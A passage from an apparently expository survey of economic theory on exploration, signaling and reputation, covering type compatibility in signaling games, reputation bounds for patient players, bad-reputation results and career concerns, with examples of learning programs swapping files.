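Staying Out is worth 0, so a sender should experiment when its index is positive. At β = 0.5, the high type's index is 0.67 and the low type's is −0.33, so only the high type experiments. At β = 0.9, the indices are 1.64 and 0.64, so both types experiment.

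The high type earns exactly 1 more than the low type in each case, so it could copy any stopping plan the low type might use and earn 1 more in every round. If both have seen the same responses, then, the high type keeps applying at least as long as the low type. A sufficiently patient high type will also keep applying until the receiver's experience outweighs its starting beliefs. By then the receiver has seen high types apply at least as often as low types, so it puts p above 1/3 and accepts.

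Fudenberg and He call the underlying relation type compatibility. An action is more compatible with one type than with another if any receiver behavior that makes the action at least tied for best for the second type makes it strictly best for the first. Going In is more compatible with the high type because it is at least tied for best for the low type only when the acceptance rate is 75% or more, and it is strictly best for the high type at any rate above 50%. Beer is more compatible with the strong type for a similar reason.

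This definition involves only the payoffs of a single round, but Fudenberg and He prove that it also determines who experiments more. Type A is more compatible with an action than type B if and only if, whenever the two share the same beliefs and discount factor and the action has the highest or joint-highest index for B, it has the strictly highest index for A. If the compatibility relation ranks the two types, which it often doesn't, an observer can therefore tell which is more inclined to try the action without knowing how patient the learners are or what they currently believe.

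### The theorem and its conditions

The main theorem extends the example to a large population with any finite number of types, signals and responses. Each round, senders are matched at random with receivers who don't know their history. Agents keep the same type for life and learn only from their own encounters. They eventually leave, and inexperienced newcomers replace them. Young senders experiment, while most older ones have settled on what works. Off-path actions therefore keep occurring at a low rate, so Bayes' rule applies to them again.

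Fudenberg and He prove that as agents become patient and long-lived, any stable pattern of play must be a Nash equilibrium with reasonable responses to off-path actions. A receiver's response to such an action must make sense under some belief that does not lower the odds of a more compatible type relative to a less compatible one. This restriction applies only if the more compatible type could earn more from the action than it does in equilibrium. Otherwise that type might rarely try the action, and receivers would have little evidence to learn from.

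A receiver can learn from experiments even when they are rare. Suppose high and low types are equally common, and high types go In ten times in a life of 10,000 rounds while low types do so five times. A receiver will almost never see an application, but when it does, it should put the chance of a high type at two in three.

In beer-quiche, the theorem rules out the equilibrium in which everyone eats quiche. Strong types try beer at least as often as weak types, so an order of beer can't make the receiver think the sender is more likely to be weak. This argument doesn't rule out the equilibrium in the variant with a large reward for fighting, because the receiver would fight even at its starting belief. Fudenberg and He prove a stronger result, that patient learners end up agreeing with the intuitive criterion in equilibria where the receiver has a strictly best response to each signal that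 senders actually use. The criterion requires the receiver to rule out types that could not gain from the unexpected action. A weak type that regularly gets quiche and no fight has little reason to try beer, while a strong type might still learn that beer gives it a better outcome. Fudenberg and He have neither a proof nor a counterexample for equilibria in which receivers mix their responses.

Whether these results apply to real learners depends on several conditions. The agents must be good Bayesian planners who begin with an open mind about every response and treat what they learn about one signal as irrelevant to the others. Receivers must also find out afterwards which type they were dealing with, either directly or from their own payoff. Without this feedback, a receiver can't learn which types experiment more, and many different beliefs can persist.

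A large, anonymous population also removes any reason to explore strategically. A sender who will never knowingly meet the same receiver again has no reputation to protect and can't train the receiver to respond differently. Two programs that swap files every night deal with each other repeatedly, so they may have both reasons to explore strategically.

The proof also requires lifetimes to grow faster than patience, so that agents spend most of their lives acting on what they have learned. Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, remove this requirement for one part of the result, proving that play approaches Nash equilibrium however quickly patience and lifetimes grow relative to each other. Their proof restricts agents' starting beliefs but allows beliefs about different situations to be correlated. They note that the relative rates may still affect which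 Nash equilibria emerge, so the restriction on responses to off-path actions does not automatically carry over.

The 2026 paper also corrects a claim in a 2022 paper by Clark, Fudenberg and He, that patient learning leads to Nash equilibrium whenever agents see how each of their games ended. The mistake is not in the type-compatibility theorem. The counterexample has three players. Two of them can each take a safe payoff of 2/5 or take a risk that reveals how the third behaves. The first player's risk pays P, the probability that the third makes a certain choice, and the second player's risk pays 1 − P. At least one of these is 1/2 or more, which is more than the safe payoff, so at least one of the two players should take the risk. But each expects to learn about the third player without taking the risk, once the other takes it, so both wait forever, however patient they are. Their starting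 beliefs also link the third player's visible first move to the choice they never see, so each safe round makes them more pessimistic about the risk. The 2022 claim does hold under the 2026 paper's restriction on starting beliefs.

### What the sender knows about the receiver

So far the senders have known nothing about the receiver's payoffs. In *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games*, Fudenberg and He (2017) assumed instead that senders and receivers know each other's payoffs. Senders with this knowledge don't experiment in the hope of a response that no sensible receiver would give.

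This knowledge can reverse the meaning of an experiment. In one example, a sender can stay Out for 0 or go In, and the receiver has three possible responses. The third, X, is never in the receiver's interest:

| Sender's payoff from going In | Up | Down | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong type** | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| **Weak type** | 1 | −1 | 3 |

If senders know that X will never happen, the strong type has more to gain from going In and experiments at least as much as the weak type. If they don't know this, the weak type may hope for the 3 points from X. Fudenberg and He show that under some starting beliefs, the weak type experiments at least as much as the strong type at every level of patience, and strictly more at some. An observer who sees a sender go In has to consider what the sender might have hoped for, including responses the observer would never give.

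Receivers can also end up with less evidence when senders know the receivers' payoffs. In another example, both types of sender get 2 from their usual signal. An alternative signal would give the first type 5, but only if the receiver chose a response that is never in the receiver's interest. The second type could get at most 1 from the alternative. Patient senders of the first type who don't know the receiver's payoffs keep trying the alternative, so receivers learn which type sends it and respond accordingly. Senders who know the payoffs can see that the alternative isn't worth trying. Receivers then have no experiments to learn from, so they keep their initial beliefs, and different initial beliefs can support different responses indefinitely.

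With payoff information, Fudenberg and He can also compare their results with forward induction. They define two conditions on equilibria. Every stable outcome of patient learning must meet the first, and the second, which is stricter, guarantees that learning can produce the outcome. Apart from some technical conditions, Banks and Sobel's divine equilibrium lies between the two. Its restriction on beliefs is therefore close to what patient experimenters would teach receivers, even though none of them is trying to send a message.

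### When a trial is evidence about type

An exploratory move is evidence of an agent's type when some types are more likely to make it than others. Among patient experimenters, some types are more likely to try an action because they stand to gain more from it. Epsilon-greedy learners with the same ε and the same preferred action are equally likely to make any given move, so the move should not change the observer's belief about type.

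The distinction affects what the observer should do. Suppose only a quarter of the senders in the In/Out game are high types. If applications are uniform noise, p stays at 1/4 and the receiver should refuse. If senders experiment with a purpose, the receiver should accept when high types apply more than 1.5 times as often as low types. Compatibility guarantees only that high types apply at least as often, so the receiver still has to learn the size of the difference from experience.

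Random exploration can also make deliberate exploration less informative. If high types go In as a deliberate experiment 3% of the time and low types 1% of the time, an observer who starts at even odds should put the chance of a high type at 75% after seeing the agent go In once. If each type also goes In at random another 10% of the time, the rates become 13% and 11%, and the observer should put that chance at only 54%.

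A purposeful trial can count for or against the learner. In the In/Out game it is a good sign, because high types have the most to gain from acceptance. Sending junk could be a bad sign. Suppose programs swap files with a new stranger every night, and some lose 1 point by sending a good file while others lose 3. Sending junk always saves the second group 2 more points than the first, so the second group has more reason to test whether strangers tolerate it. A partner that knows these programs plan their experiments would be right to treat a junk file as a sign that the sender is the type that loses 3 points.

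## How much does exploration cost a reputation over a long relationship?

Economists use reputation games to study long relationships. In these games, one long-lived player meets a sequence of observers, who each play only once but can see what happened before. The observers think the player is probably an ordinary strategist, but they give a small probability to its being a commitment type, which follows one fixed rule whatever its incentives. A strategist can profit by imitating the commitment type, but exploration can spoil the imitation by making the player depart from the rule.

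### A reputation that one lapse can destroy

These models grew out of a puzzle about a chain store. A monopolist has shops in 20 towns and faces a possible rival in each town in turn. If the rival stays out, the monopolist gets 2 points and the rival gets 0. If the rival enters, the monopolist can give way, so that it gets 0 and the rival gets 1/2, or start a price war, in which the monopolist loses 1 point and the rival loses 1/2. Selten showed that the monopolist has no reason to fight in any town, even though it seems that fighting early should scare off later rivals. In the last town there are no later rivals to scare off, so the monopolist gives way. Fighting in the town before would therefore deter nobody, and the same argument applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

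Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, solved the puzzle by making the rivals slightly unsure of the monopolist's payoffs. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that it enjoys price wars. In the equilibrium that Kreps and Wilson describe, rivals stay out of the first 17 towns, because even a monopolist that dislikes fighting would fight there to protect its reputation. (Milgrom and Roberts explored many of the same issues in a companion article, with more detail about how firms compete.)

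Suppose the first rival enters anyway and the monopolist gives way as an experiment. All later rivals take this as proof of weakness, so the monopolist can expect no points from the other 19 towns. If it had fought, it would have lost 1 point and then expected 32, so the experiment lowers its expected total by 31 points.

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a more general result. If observers give any positive probability to a type that always takes the action the long-lived player would most like to commit to in public, a patient enough player earns almost as much in every Nash equilibrium as it would from that commitment.

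To see why, suppose the program in the file swap meets a new partner every night, and each partner can see everything the program has sent before. The partner must decide whether to trust tonight's file or guard against it before learning what it is. The payoffs, with the program's first, come from an example in a survey by Mailath and Samuelson (2013), *Reputations in Repeated Games*:

| | Partner trusts | Partner guards |
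|---|---|---|
| **Good file** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Junk file** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Sending junk always earns the program 1 point more than sending a good file, and a partner should trust it only if the chance of a good file is at least 1/2. Without a commitment type, the program could be stuck sending junk to guarded partners forever, earning 1 point a night.

Suppose instead that partners see a 1% chance that the program is a commitment type, one that always sends good files. *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (Dalkıran and Yüksel, 2016) analyzes a strategist who imitates this type. A partner guards only if they put the chance of a good file at 1/2 or less. Since the commitment type always sends a good file, belief in that type at least doubles when one arrives. It goes from 1% to at least 2%, then 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%, so partners guard on six nights at most. The program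 loses 2 points on each of these nights, or at most 12 points over the whole relationship. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is guaranteed an average of at least 1.88 points a night.

One exploratory junk file removes this guarantee. The commitment type never sends junk, so the belief that the agent is that type falls to zero, and later good files cannot raise it again.

The program does not necessarily lose its income as well. Mailath and Samuelson note that a patient program known to be a strategist can earn anything from 1 to 2 points a night, depending on the equilibrium. Li and Pei's *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (2021) shows that strategists may even depart from the commitment action often. By their formula, this game has equilibria in which a very patient program sends good files only about a third of the time and still averages 2 points. Partners anticipate these departures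 and trust the program only in periods when a good file is likely enough. An exploratory departure is damaging when partners had ruled it out.

### When partners allow for an honest explorer

Partners might instead consider a commitment type that sends junk 5% of the time, like the cooperative explorer described earlier. A junk file then makes this type seem less likely to them but doesn't rule it out.

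Pei (2021), in *Reputation for Playing Mixed Actions*, gives a close parallel. An ethical firm always provides good service unless its worker is sick. Customers see the service but not the sickness, so the firm seems to choose at random. Pei explains that if customers care only about the service and their own choice, a small amount of randomness makes only a small difference to what a patient firm can guarantee itself. In the file swap, a program that partners trusted to send good files 95% of the time would average 2.05 points, slightly more than one that always sent good files. Its partners would average 2.85 points instead of 3.

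Randomness also slows down learning, and Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, introduced a method that shows by how much. It uses relative entropy, which measures how fast observations tell two hypotheses apart. If the true probabilities are p and the observer predicts q, the relative entropy is

$$d(p\|q)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

It is zero when the prediction is right and grows as the prediction gets worse.

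Suppose partners give the commitment type a prior probability μ. Whatever else they believe, they must give any sequence of files at least μ times the probability that the commitment type gives it. The ratio of the second probability to the first is therefore at most 1/μ, and its logarithm is at most −ln μ. Relative entropy adds up from night to night, so this also limits the total:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[d(\hat p\,\|\,p_t)\right]\le -\ln\mu .$$

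Here p̂ is the commitment type's actual mix of files and p_t is the mix that partners predict on night t. The average is over the records that could arise if the program behaved like the commitment type.

For a prior of 0.01, the limit is about 4.6. If each night of harmful mistrust contributes at least 0.1, there can be at most about 46 such nights on average, however long the relationship lasts. Each such night contributes about 0.1 when the program always sends good files and its partners can judge a file correctly only 72% of the time.

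The same division gives limits for explorers. The table shows the largest average number of guarded nights for a program that imitates a commitment type with a prior of 0.01:

| How often the commitment type sends junk | Partners judge every file correctly | Partners judge two files in three correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.6 | 81 |
| 1% | 7.2 | 85 |
| 5% | 9.3 | 101 |
| 20% | 23.9 | 229 |

With accurate observation, exploring 5% of the time raises the limit on guarded nights by fewer than three. Noise has a much larger effect, because it makes good files look like junk whether or not the program explores. Mailath and Samuelson point out that reputation can still be worth more under noise. If partners judge two files in three correctly, a program that everyone knows to be a strategist cannot earn more than 1 point a night in equilibrium, while the guarantee for a patient imitator still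 approaches 2.

All these limits hold only if partners initially considered that the agent might be an honest explorer. In *Trust and Betrayals*, Pei (2020) doubts that types that randomise mechanically are plausible, since it isn't clear what reasonable goals would produce them. The objection is weaker for software, because programmers write epsilon-greedy rules on purpose. In Pei's alternative model, which has no commitment types, every seller is tempted to cheat, and sellers differ only in how much good service costs them. In the equilibria he constructs, even the seller with the lowest cost sometimes lapses while buyers are still learning. The others can therefore lapse without revealing that their costs are higher, and rebuild their reputations afterwards.

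Small amounts of randomness can substantially reduce a player's payoff if the player also knows something that affects what observers should do. Pei's paper on mixed actions describes a firm that knows which of three products suits its customers. If the commitment type always makes a high effort, a patient firm whose customers should buy the best product is guaranteed about 1 point per round. If the commitment type very occasionally makes an intermediate effort instead, there is an equilibrium in which this firm gets only 1/2, however patient it is. In that equilibrium, some firms whose customers should buy a different product make a high effort more often than the commitment type does, and others make an intermediate effort more often. Customers therefore take either effort level as evidence that they should buy something else.

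### How long an honest explorer needs to prove itself

Suppose partners already know that the program is either an honest explorer that sends junk 5% of the time or an opportunist that sends junk 20% of the time. They start at even odds and want to be 95% sure, which means odds of 19 to 1. If the program is the explorer, the logarithm of the odds rises each night by an average of

$$0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.20}+0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.80}\approx 0.094 .$$

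The logarithm of 19 is 2.94, so the explorer needs about 31 nights. If it sent junk only 1% of the time, the average gain would be 0.181 and it would need about 16. A program that never sent junk would still need 13 or 14, so exploring at 1% adds only a few nights. The number of nights rises steeply as the explorer's rate approaches the opportunist's, reaching about 80 at 10% and about 350 at 15%.

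These are averages, and luck matters a lot over such a short period. After 31 nights, the 5% explorer has reached the 95% mark only if it has sent no more than one junk file, and the chance of that is about 54%.

### Why reputations fade

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that a strategist cannot imitate a commitment type forever if observers see only noisy signals of its actions. The result applies when a strategist would not choose the commitment type's action if the game were played only once, as with good files in the file swap.

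If partners observe a strategist's actions perfectly, it can imitate the commitment type indefinitely, because any departure would expose it and partners could punish it from then on. Noise removes this threat, since a partner who sees junk can't be sure the program sent it.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose partners never stop believing that they may be facing the commitment type. They must then expect the strategist and the commitment type to behave almost identically, because otherwise they could tell the two apart from the growing record. Since they expect the same behavior from both, the latest file hardly affects what they do. A strategist that works this out can send junk with almost no damage to its reputation, so it stops behaving like the commitment type. Partners can then identify it from the record, which contradicts the assumption.

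The result also holds when actions are perfectly observed, if the commitment type itself randomises. It applies to a strategist that poses as an honest explorer, because partners will overlook one extra junk file, but not to a program that really follows the explorer's rule. On average, partners grow more confident that such a program is an honest explorer.

The guarantee to patient players still holds when a reputation fades, because it concerns the average payoff calculated at the start. With a discount factor of 0.99, payoffs after night 500 carry less than 1% of the weight in that average. Mailath and Samuelson describe equilibria of the noisy game in which the program's expected payoff at the outset is more than 1.75 points a night, although it will almost certainly end up sending junk to guarded partners forever. The fading matters more to partners who arrive late.

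### Changing types and short records

Cripps and colleagues concluded that lasting reputations need some source of fresh uncertainty about the player's type, such as a change of type. In a model by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, covered in Mailath and Samuelson's survey, a new player with a newly drawn type occasionally replaces the old one without observers noticing. Suppose the chance of replacement is 0.1% a night and 1% of new programs always send good files. With perfect observation, a junk file then lowers belief in the commitment type to one in 100,000 instead of zero. Even if every partner guards, 15 good files in a row are enough to bring this belief back above one half. The possibility of replacement therefore limits a loss that would have been permanent to at most 15 guarded nights, or 30 points. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson show that if replacements are rare but the player is patient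 enough, it can secure nearly the full commitment payoff after any history.

Reputations can also last if observers see only part of the record. If partners see only the last ten files, any junk file drops out of view after ten nights. An explorer that sends junk 5% of the time would show a clean record on 60% of nights, compared with 11% for an opportunist that sends it 20% of the time. In a model by Liu and Skrzypacz, a strategist takes advantage of the limited record by behaving well until its visible record is clean, cheating at once, and then starting to rebuild.

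Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, assumes that observers see only how many times the player took each action in the last K rounds, not the order. He studies games in which the player gives up less by behaving well when observers trust it. In these games, a patient player can secure its commitment payoff even if K is 1.

When observers remember further back, more of them notice a lapse, but each can also have less reason to punish it. If a seller cheats once every K rounds, a buyer who sees one lapse in the record puts the chance of being cheated this time at only about 1/K. If K is 20, the buyer would probably keep trusting the seller. That would benefit both an honest explorer that lapses one round in twenty and a seller that cheats on schedule.

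Short records work much less well when observers also copy one another. In Pei's *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020), each buyer sees the seller's last K actions and the choices of all earlier buyers. In some equilibria, the seller averages no more than it would get in the worst equilibrium of a single round, however patient it is. Buyers still learn, but they may learn more slowly when the seller is more patient, and the losses from early mistrust offset the later gains.

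### What is different about a learner

Most of these results assume that the player either follows a fixed rule or plans ahead with full knowledge of the game, whereas a learning program does neither.

Part of the theory still applies to a learning agent, because Mailath and Samuelson allow a commitment type to follow any strategy, including one that responds to past events. Partners could therefore treat an entire learning algorithm as a type, and Gossner's bound would still limit their prediction errors. Even if they gave the right algorithm and settings a prior of one in a million, the limit would rise only from 4.6 to 13.8. But the bound only means that partners will come to predict the program well, including any junk it learns to send.

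The payoff guarantee is more fragile because it depends on the player knowing that imitation will be rewarded. A strategist knows that six good files will win its partners' trust, but a learner that starts out mistrusted finds only that good files earn 0 and junk earns 1. An epsilon-greedy learner that prefers junk, with ε at 5%, has about a one in four billion chance of producing six good files in its first six tries.

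In the replacement model, types change by chance regardless of what partners do, but a learner changes partly because of how partners treat it. In the earlier example, a late punishment lowered the program's estimate for cooperating. Evidence about a learner also goes out of date. The explorer in the earlier calculation needed about 31 nights to prove itself at a steady 5%. If its rule changes faster than that, partners may never become confident about its current rule.

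The original file swap also differs from the standard model in that the same two programs meet every night. Mailath and Samuelson explain that guarantees are harder to obtain when both sides are long-lived. A result by Evans and Thomas requires a commitment type that punishes the other side for longer and longer periods, and a player far more patient than its partner.

Partners may also ignore the possibility of change and just count good and junk files. Jehiel and Samuelson modelled observers who do this, and who assume that every type sends junk at some fixed rate. A patient strategist sends good files until the count earns it trust. It then sends junk whenever it can without losing that trust, and the observers never identify it as a strategist. A learner that tracked the same count might arrive at this pattern by trial and error.

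## Can fear of being misread stop useful exploration?

The reputations in the previous section mostly helped the player, because observers thought it might be a type that always behaves well. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) studied observers who suspect a bad type instead. In their model, a player's wish to look good can destroy all the value of its relationship with customers, even when the player wants exactly what they want.

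### The honest mechanic

Each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. Each customer comes only once and can see which repairs the mechanic did before, but not which repairs those cars needed. Wolitzky (2024) works through the argument step by step in *Reputation in Markets*, a set of lecture notes.

Suppose a customer gains 1 point from the right repair and loses 2 from the wrong one. An honest mechanic has the same payoffs. A dishonest mechanic replaces the engine every time. If the customer stays away, the customer and the mechanic both get 0.

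Customers start out thinking there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is dishonest. A mechanic who always does the right repair replaces half the engines, so each new engine doubles the odds of dishonesty, while a single tune-up proves honesty. Customers should stay away once the chance of dishonesty passes two in three, which takes eight engines in a row. An honest mechanic would have only a 1 in 256 chance of starting with such a run, but this small risk is enough to ruin the business:

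1. Suppose the first seven cars needed engines and the eighth does too. Replacing the engine earns the mechanic 1 point, and then the customers leave. Doing a tune-up costs 2 points but proves that the mechanic is honest. If customers always hire a mechanic they know to be honest, the tune-up is the better choice for any discount factor above 0.75.
2. The eighth customer can work this out. An honest mechanic would now do a tune-up whatever the car needs, and a dishonest one would replace the engine. Either way the customer loses half a point on average, so the customer stays away.
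3. Seven engines in a row are now enough to end the business. The mechanic therefore has the same reason to do a tune-up on the seventh car, and the seventh customer stays away too. The argument continues back to the first customer.

Nobody ever hires the mechanic, even though there is a 99% chance that he is honest. If customers don't always hire a mechanic they know to be honest, there are equilibria in which they sometimes hire one they are unsure about. Ely and Välimäki showed that even then, the honest mechanic's average payoff approaches zero as he becomes more patient.

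The mechanic is not exploring, but the same problem can arise with a useful trial. If a bad type would make that trial more often, a good type has a reason to avoid it. *(Bad) Reputation in Relational Contracting* studies a related problem in a bandit model, where an agent controls the risky arm and wants the principal to keep trying it for as long as possible, whether or not the arm can produce anything of value.

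### When this happens and what prevents it

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, worked out how general the problem is. They prove that a very patient player can do no better than if nobody took part, provided that:

- Observers can refuse to take part, and refusing hides what the player would have done.
- Anything the player could do to attract them sometimes produces a bad signal, such as an engine replacement, that a bad type produces more often.
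- The player can make the bad signal less likely by doing something that observers don't want, such as an unnecessary tune-up.
- Losing the observers is the worst thing that can happen to the player.
- Types committed to good behavior are not too common relative to bad types.

Their other example is a teacher whose students see only past course evaluations. Good teaching gets a good evaluation 90% of the time and poor teaching 10% of the time, but the teacher can also manipulate the result. A teacher who fears that one more poor evaluation will drive students away has a reason to do so. Because manipulation makes the result certain, teaching well is then wasted effort. Students foresee this and don't take the class.

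The problem can disappear if one of these conditions fails. If observers can see exactly what the player did, including how the mechanic's repair depended on the car's condition, an honest player can show that it is honest. Ely and colleagues show that the problem persists even when later customers learn whether each repaired car worked, as long as the mechanic's diagnosis is occasionally wrong. This suggests that publishing the outcome of an agent's trial may not help much if observers still can't see why the agent ran the trial.

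If the mechanic can visibly give customers enough money to make even a wrong repair worth accepting, one such gift can also show that the mechanic is not the dishonest type. A punishment worse than losing customers can work too, if it follows the signals that dodging produces.

Customers may also think the mechanic could be a type committed to honesty whatever the incentives. In the example, they would always come in if they thought the probability of this type was above one third. But when both committed types are rare, the honest type has to be far more common than the dishonest one, and the required ratio grows without limit as both become rarer.

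Ely and Välimäki also show that the parties can avoid the losses when they all have long-run objectives. Two programs that swap files every night are therefore more likely to avoid them than a program that meets a new partner each time.

Some evidence suggests that real customers punish unwelcome reports. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, a study of vehicle emission inspections in California, found that car owners were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. But owners want their cars to pass, so their choices don't show that they took a failed test as a sign that the firm was dishonest.

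### Why a better reputation can mean fewer trials

The customers worried that the mechanic was dishonest. Experts can also become too cautious when observers doubt only their ability, because their future pay or influence depends on how able they seem. Economists call this a career concern.

Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, model an expert who recommends either a safe option or a risky one. The safe option reveals nothing about the expert, so the expert's reputation stays the same. The risky option succeeds or fails in public. The expert recommends it only if its chance of success is at least

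$$\bar p=\frac{\text{loss from failure}}{\text{gain from success}+\text{bonus for success}+\text{loss from failure}},$$

where the gain and loss are changes in the value of the expert's reputation.

Suppose able experts succeed in 80% of their risky projects and less able ones in 60%. An expert's reputation is the probability that observers give to the expert being able, and the expert values each percentage point equally. Bayes' rule gives the following:

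| Reputation now | After a success | After a failure | Lowest acceptable chance of success | With a success bonus worth 5 points of reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 11% | 64% | 47% |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 76% | 59% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 98% | 80% | 16% |

Observers already expect the expert at 80% to succeed, so a success adds only 4 points while a failure removes 13. The expert at 20% gains 5 points from a success and loses 9 from a failure, so that expert can accept a riskier project.

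With a bonus, the bar rises as the expert's reputation goes from 20% to 80%, but is much lower at 99%. An expert whom observers trust almost completely has little reputation to lose from one failure, so the bonus matters more. Lukyanov and Vlasova's result, that the bar rises with reputation, holds only if the penalty for failure grows fast enough relative to the reward for success. They give an example of a reversal, in which successes become much more valuable as the expert's reputation rises.

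Organizations may accept risky proposals more often from experts they trust, but in this model that doesn't change experts' threshold for proposing a trial, because a higher acceptance rate scales the expected gain and loss equally. Stricter approval leads to fewer trials without changing which ones experts propose.

The formula treats the reputational gain and loss as fixed, although they depend on which projects experts propose. In the table, the bar without a bonus equals the success rate observers expect. If experts propose only projects more likely to succeed than that, observers come to expect a higher rate and the bar rises again, until nobody proposes anything. Experts who value reputation in this way need some other reason to try risky projects, such as a bonus or a stake in the outcome.

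Fear for one's reputation can also keep a failing trial going. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) describes a 2020 model by Halac and Kremer in which a manager learns privately how a project is doing and loses reputation by acknowledging failure. The manager therefore delays acknowledging it, and the delay can be worse for projects that looked more promising.

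### Paying for failed trials

Lukyanov and colleagues ask how an organization should encourage an adviser who is too cautious. The adviser has a stake in each project and would agree with the organization about which ones to try if not for career concerns. But observers see only that the adviser proposed a project and whether it worked. They judge a barely acceptable proposal by the average quality of all proposals, which is higher. The adviser therefore expects to lose reputation by making such a proposal, and holds back some worthwhile projects.

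The paper proves that paying the adviser after a failure costs less than paying a bonus for success, though the bonus seems the more natural remedy. In the paper's numerical example, the adviser is 51% confident in a barely acceptable project, while the average proposal has a 63% chance of success. To make proposing the barely acceptable project worth 1 point more on average, the organization could pay 1.97 points after a success or 2.03 after a failure. But it has to offer the same terms on every proposal. Since 63% of proposals succeed and 37% fail, the success bonus costs an average of 1.24 points per proposal and the failure payment 0.75, which is about 39% less.

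In the example, rewarding failure gives the adviser little reason to propose bad projects, because the reward is only 0.028 points and the adviser's own loss from a failure is 0.4. The general result also requires the adviser to have a large enough stake in success.

The organization should remove only some of the excess caution, because giving up a few barely worthwhile projects loses almost nothing and saves on payments. In the example, the adviser should ideally propose a risky project 50% of the time. The adviser does so 45% of the time without payments and 48.5% under the best payment scheme.

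Confidential review that catches some bad projects before launch can replace some of the payments. A veto that outsiders can see damages the adviser's reputation as much as a failed launch would, but the damage is smaller if they can't tell a veto from safe advice. This helps only while the adviser still needs encouragement. In the example, the adviser no longer needs it once confidential review catches about 5% of bad projects, and may become too bold if review catches more.

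### Avoiding a test by letting others forget

An agent can also protect its reputation by making it harder for others to test its judgment. In *Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026), an adviser warns a series of workers that their projects need an expensive method. Each worker can use that method, which always works, or try the standard one, which fails only if the warning was right. Trying the standard method is therefore a good test of the adviser's judgment, while using the expensive one reveals little about it.

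A new worker can learn the standard method by watching her predecessor use it. Learning takes effort, so she does so only if she expects it to save her more effort on her own project. If she hasn't learned the method, she can still use it, but reconstructing it takes extra effort.

In the equilibrium that Lashkery and Lukyanov construct, the adviser first allows a test. If the result improves the adviser's reputation, the adviser withholds the next project. Nobody uses the standard method during the resulting gap, so the incoming worker can't learn it and chooses the expensive method when projects resume. If workers could remember how to use the standard method through the gap, the adviser would prefer to release the project immediately.

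The adviser avoids tests because each gain in reputation is worth less than the one before. In the model, a reputation of p is worth 2p − p². A guaranteed reputation of 50% is worth 0.75, while an even chance of 30% or 70% is worth 0.71 on average. Occasional outside assessments eventually expose a less able adviser, but this can take a long time. Lashkery and Lukyanov prove that the pattern can occur in one numerical example and in cases close to it, but they don't show that it is common.

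### When trying something bold looks like ability

Career concerns can also encourage risky choices. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) shows that this depends heavily on how observers reward reputation. An expert can give a client simple advice to act, or conditional advice to act only if a certain condition holds. Simple advice is right half the time and reveals nothing about the expert. Suppose conditional advice is right 90% of the time if the expert is competent and 50% of the time otherwise.

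If the expert starts with a reputation of 50%, conditional advice is right 70% of the time overall. The expert's reputation rises to 64% if the advice is right and falls to 17% if it is wrong. The expert gets 1 point for being right and another for keeping the job, so the expected payoffs depend on the client's standard for rehiring:

| Reputation needed to keep the job | Simple advice | Conditional advice |
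|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The expert avoids the test only when the expert already meets the standard but could fall below it after a mistake. At 60%, the expert can keep the job only by passing the test. Davies also proves that experts choose the more revealing advice whenever each gain in reputation is worth at least as much as the one before.

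Being observed can also make people too bold. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) describes managers who want to look like fast learners. According to Lashkery and Lukyanov's summary, these managers at first rely too heavily on their private information and later become reluctant to revise their decisions. Lukyanov and colleagues also cite Chen's 2015 result that advisers who privately know their own ability may take on too many risky projects.

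### Stopping trials or hiding them

Observers who punish every trial might end up with agents that stop learning or that learn where observers can't see them. The models support the first possibility. Ely and Välimäki proved that fear of a bad inference can end a useful relationship, and Lukyanov and colleagues proved that it can suppress worthwhile projects. Both results concern agents that foresee how observers will react. An epsilon-greedy program doesn't foresee reactions, so punishment may change which action it prefers, but it will keep making random trials until someone lowers ε.

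None of these results shows that punishment pushes agents to run trials in secret, so the second possibility is still a conjecture. In Halac and Kremer's model, a manager delays recognizing bad news about a project already under way. In Lashkery and Lukyanov's, an adviser avoids a public test but learns nothing in private. Whether agents would hide their trials probably depends on how easily they could do so, and on what observers would conclude about an agent that never seemed to explore.

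## What happens when learning algorithms explore in front of one another?

The experts in the previous section held back from trials because they foresaw how observers would react. Most learning algorithms don't foresee such reactions. Researchers have had these algorithms play simulated games with one another at different exploration rates, and found that more exploration lowers cooperation in some games and raises it in others.

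An exploratory defection can do harm in several ways. A partner whose rule is to answer defection with defection will retaliate. Even without retaliation, other agents train on the results of the defection and can learn bad habits from them. When many agents share one neural network, their random actions can also make the network distinguish less clearly between cooperating and defecting. Only retaliation resembles a misreading of character, and a partner can retaliate without forming any view of why the defection occurred.

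### Retaliation in a trust game

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding trust*, simulated two Q-learners in a trust game. One player, the trustor, has 1 point and can keep it or hand it over. If the trustor hands it over, the point triples, and the other player, the trustee, either returns half, leaving each with 1.5 points, or keeps all 3. The players swap roles each round and base their choices on what both did in the round before.

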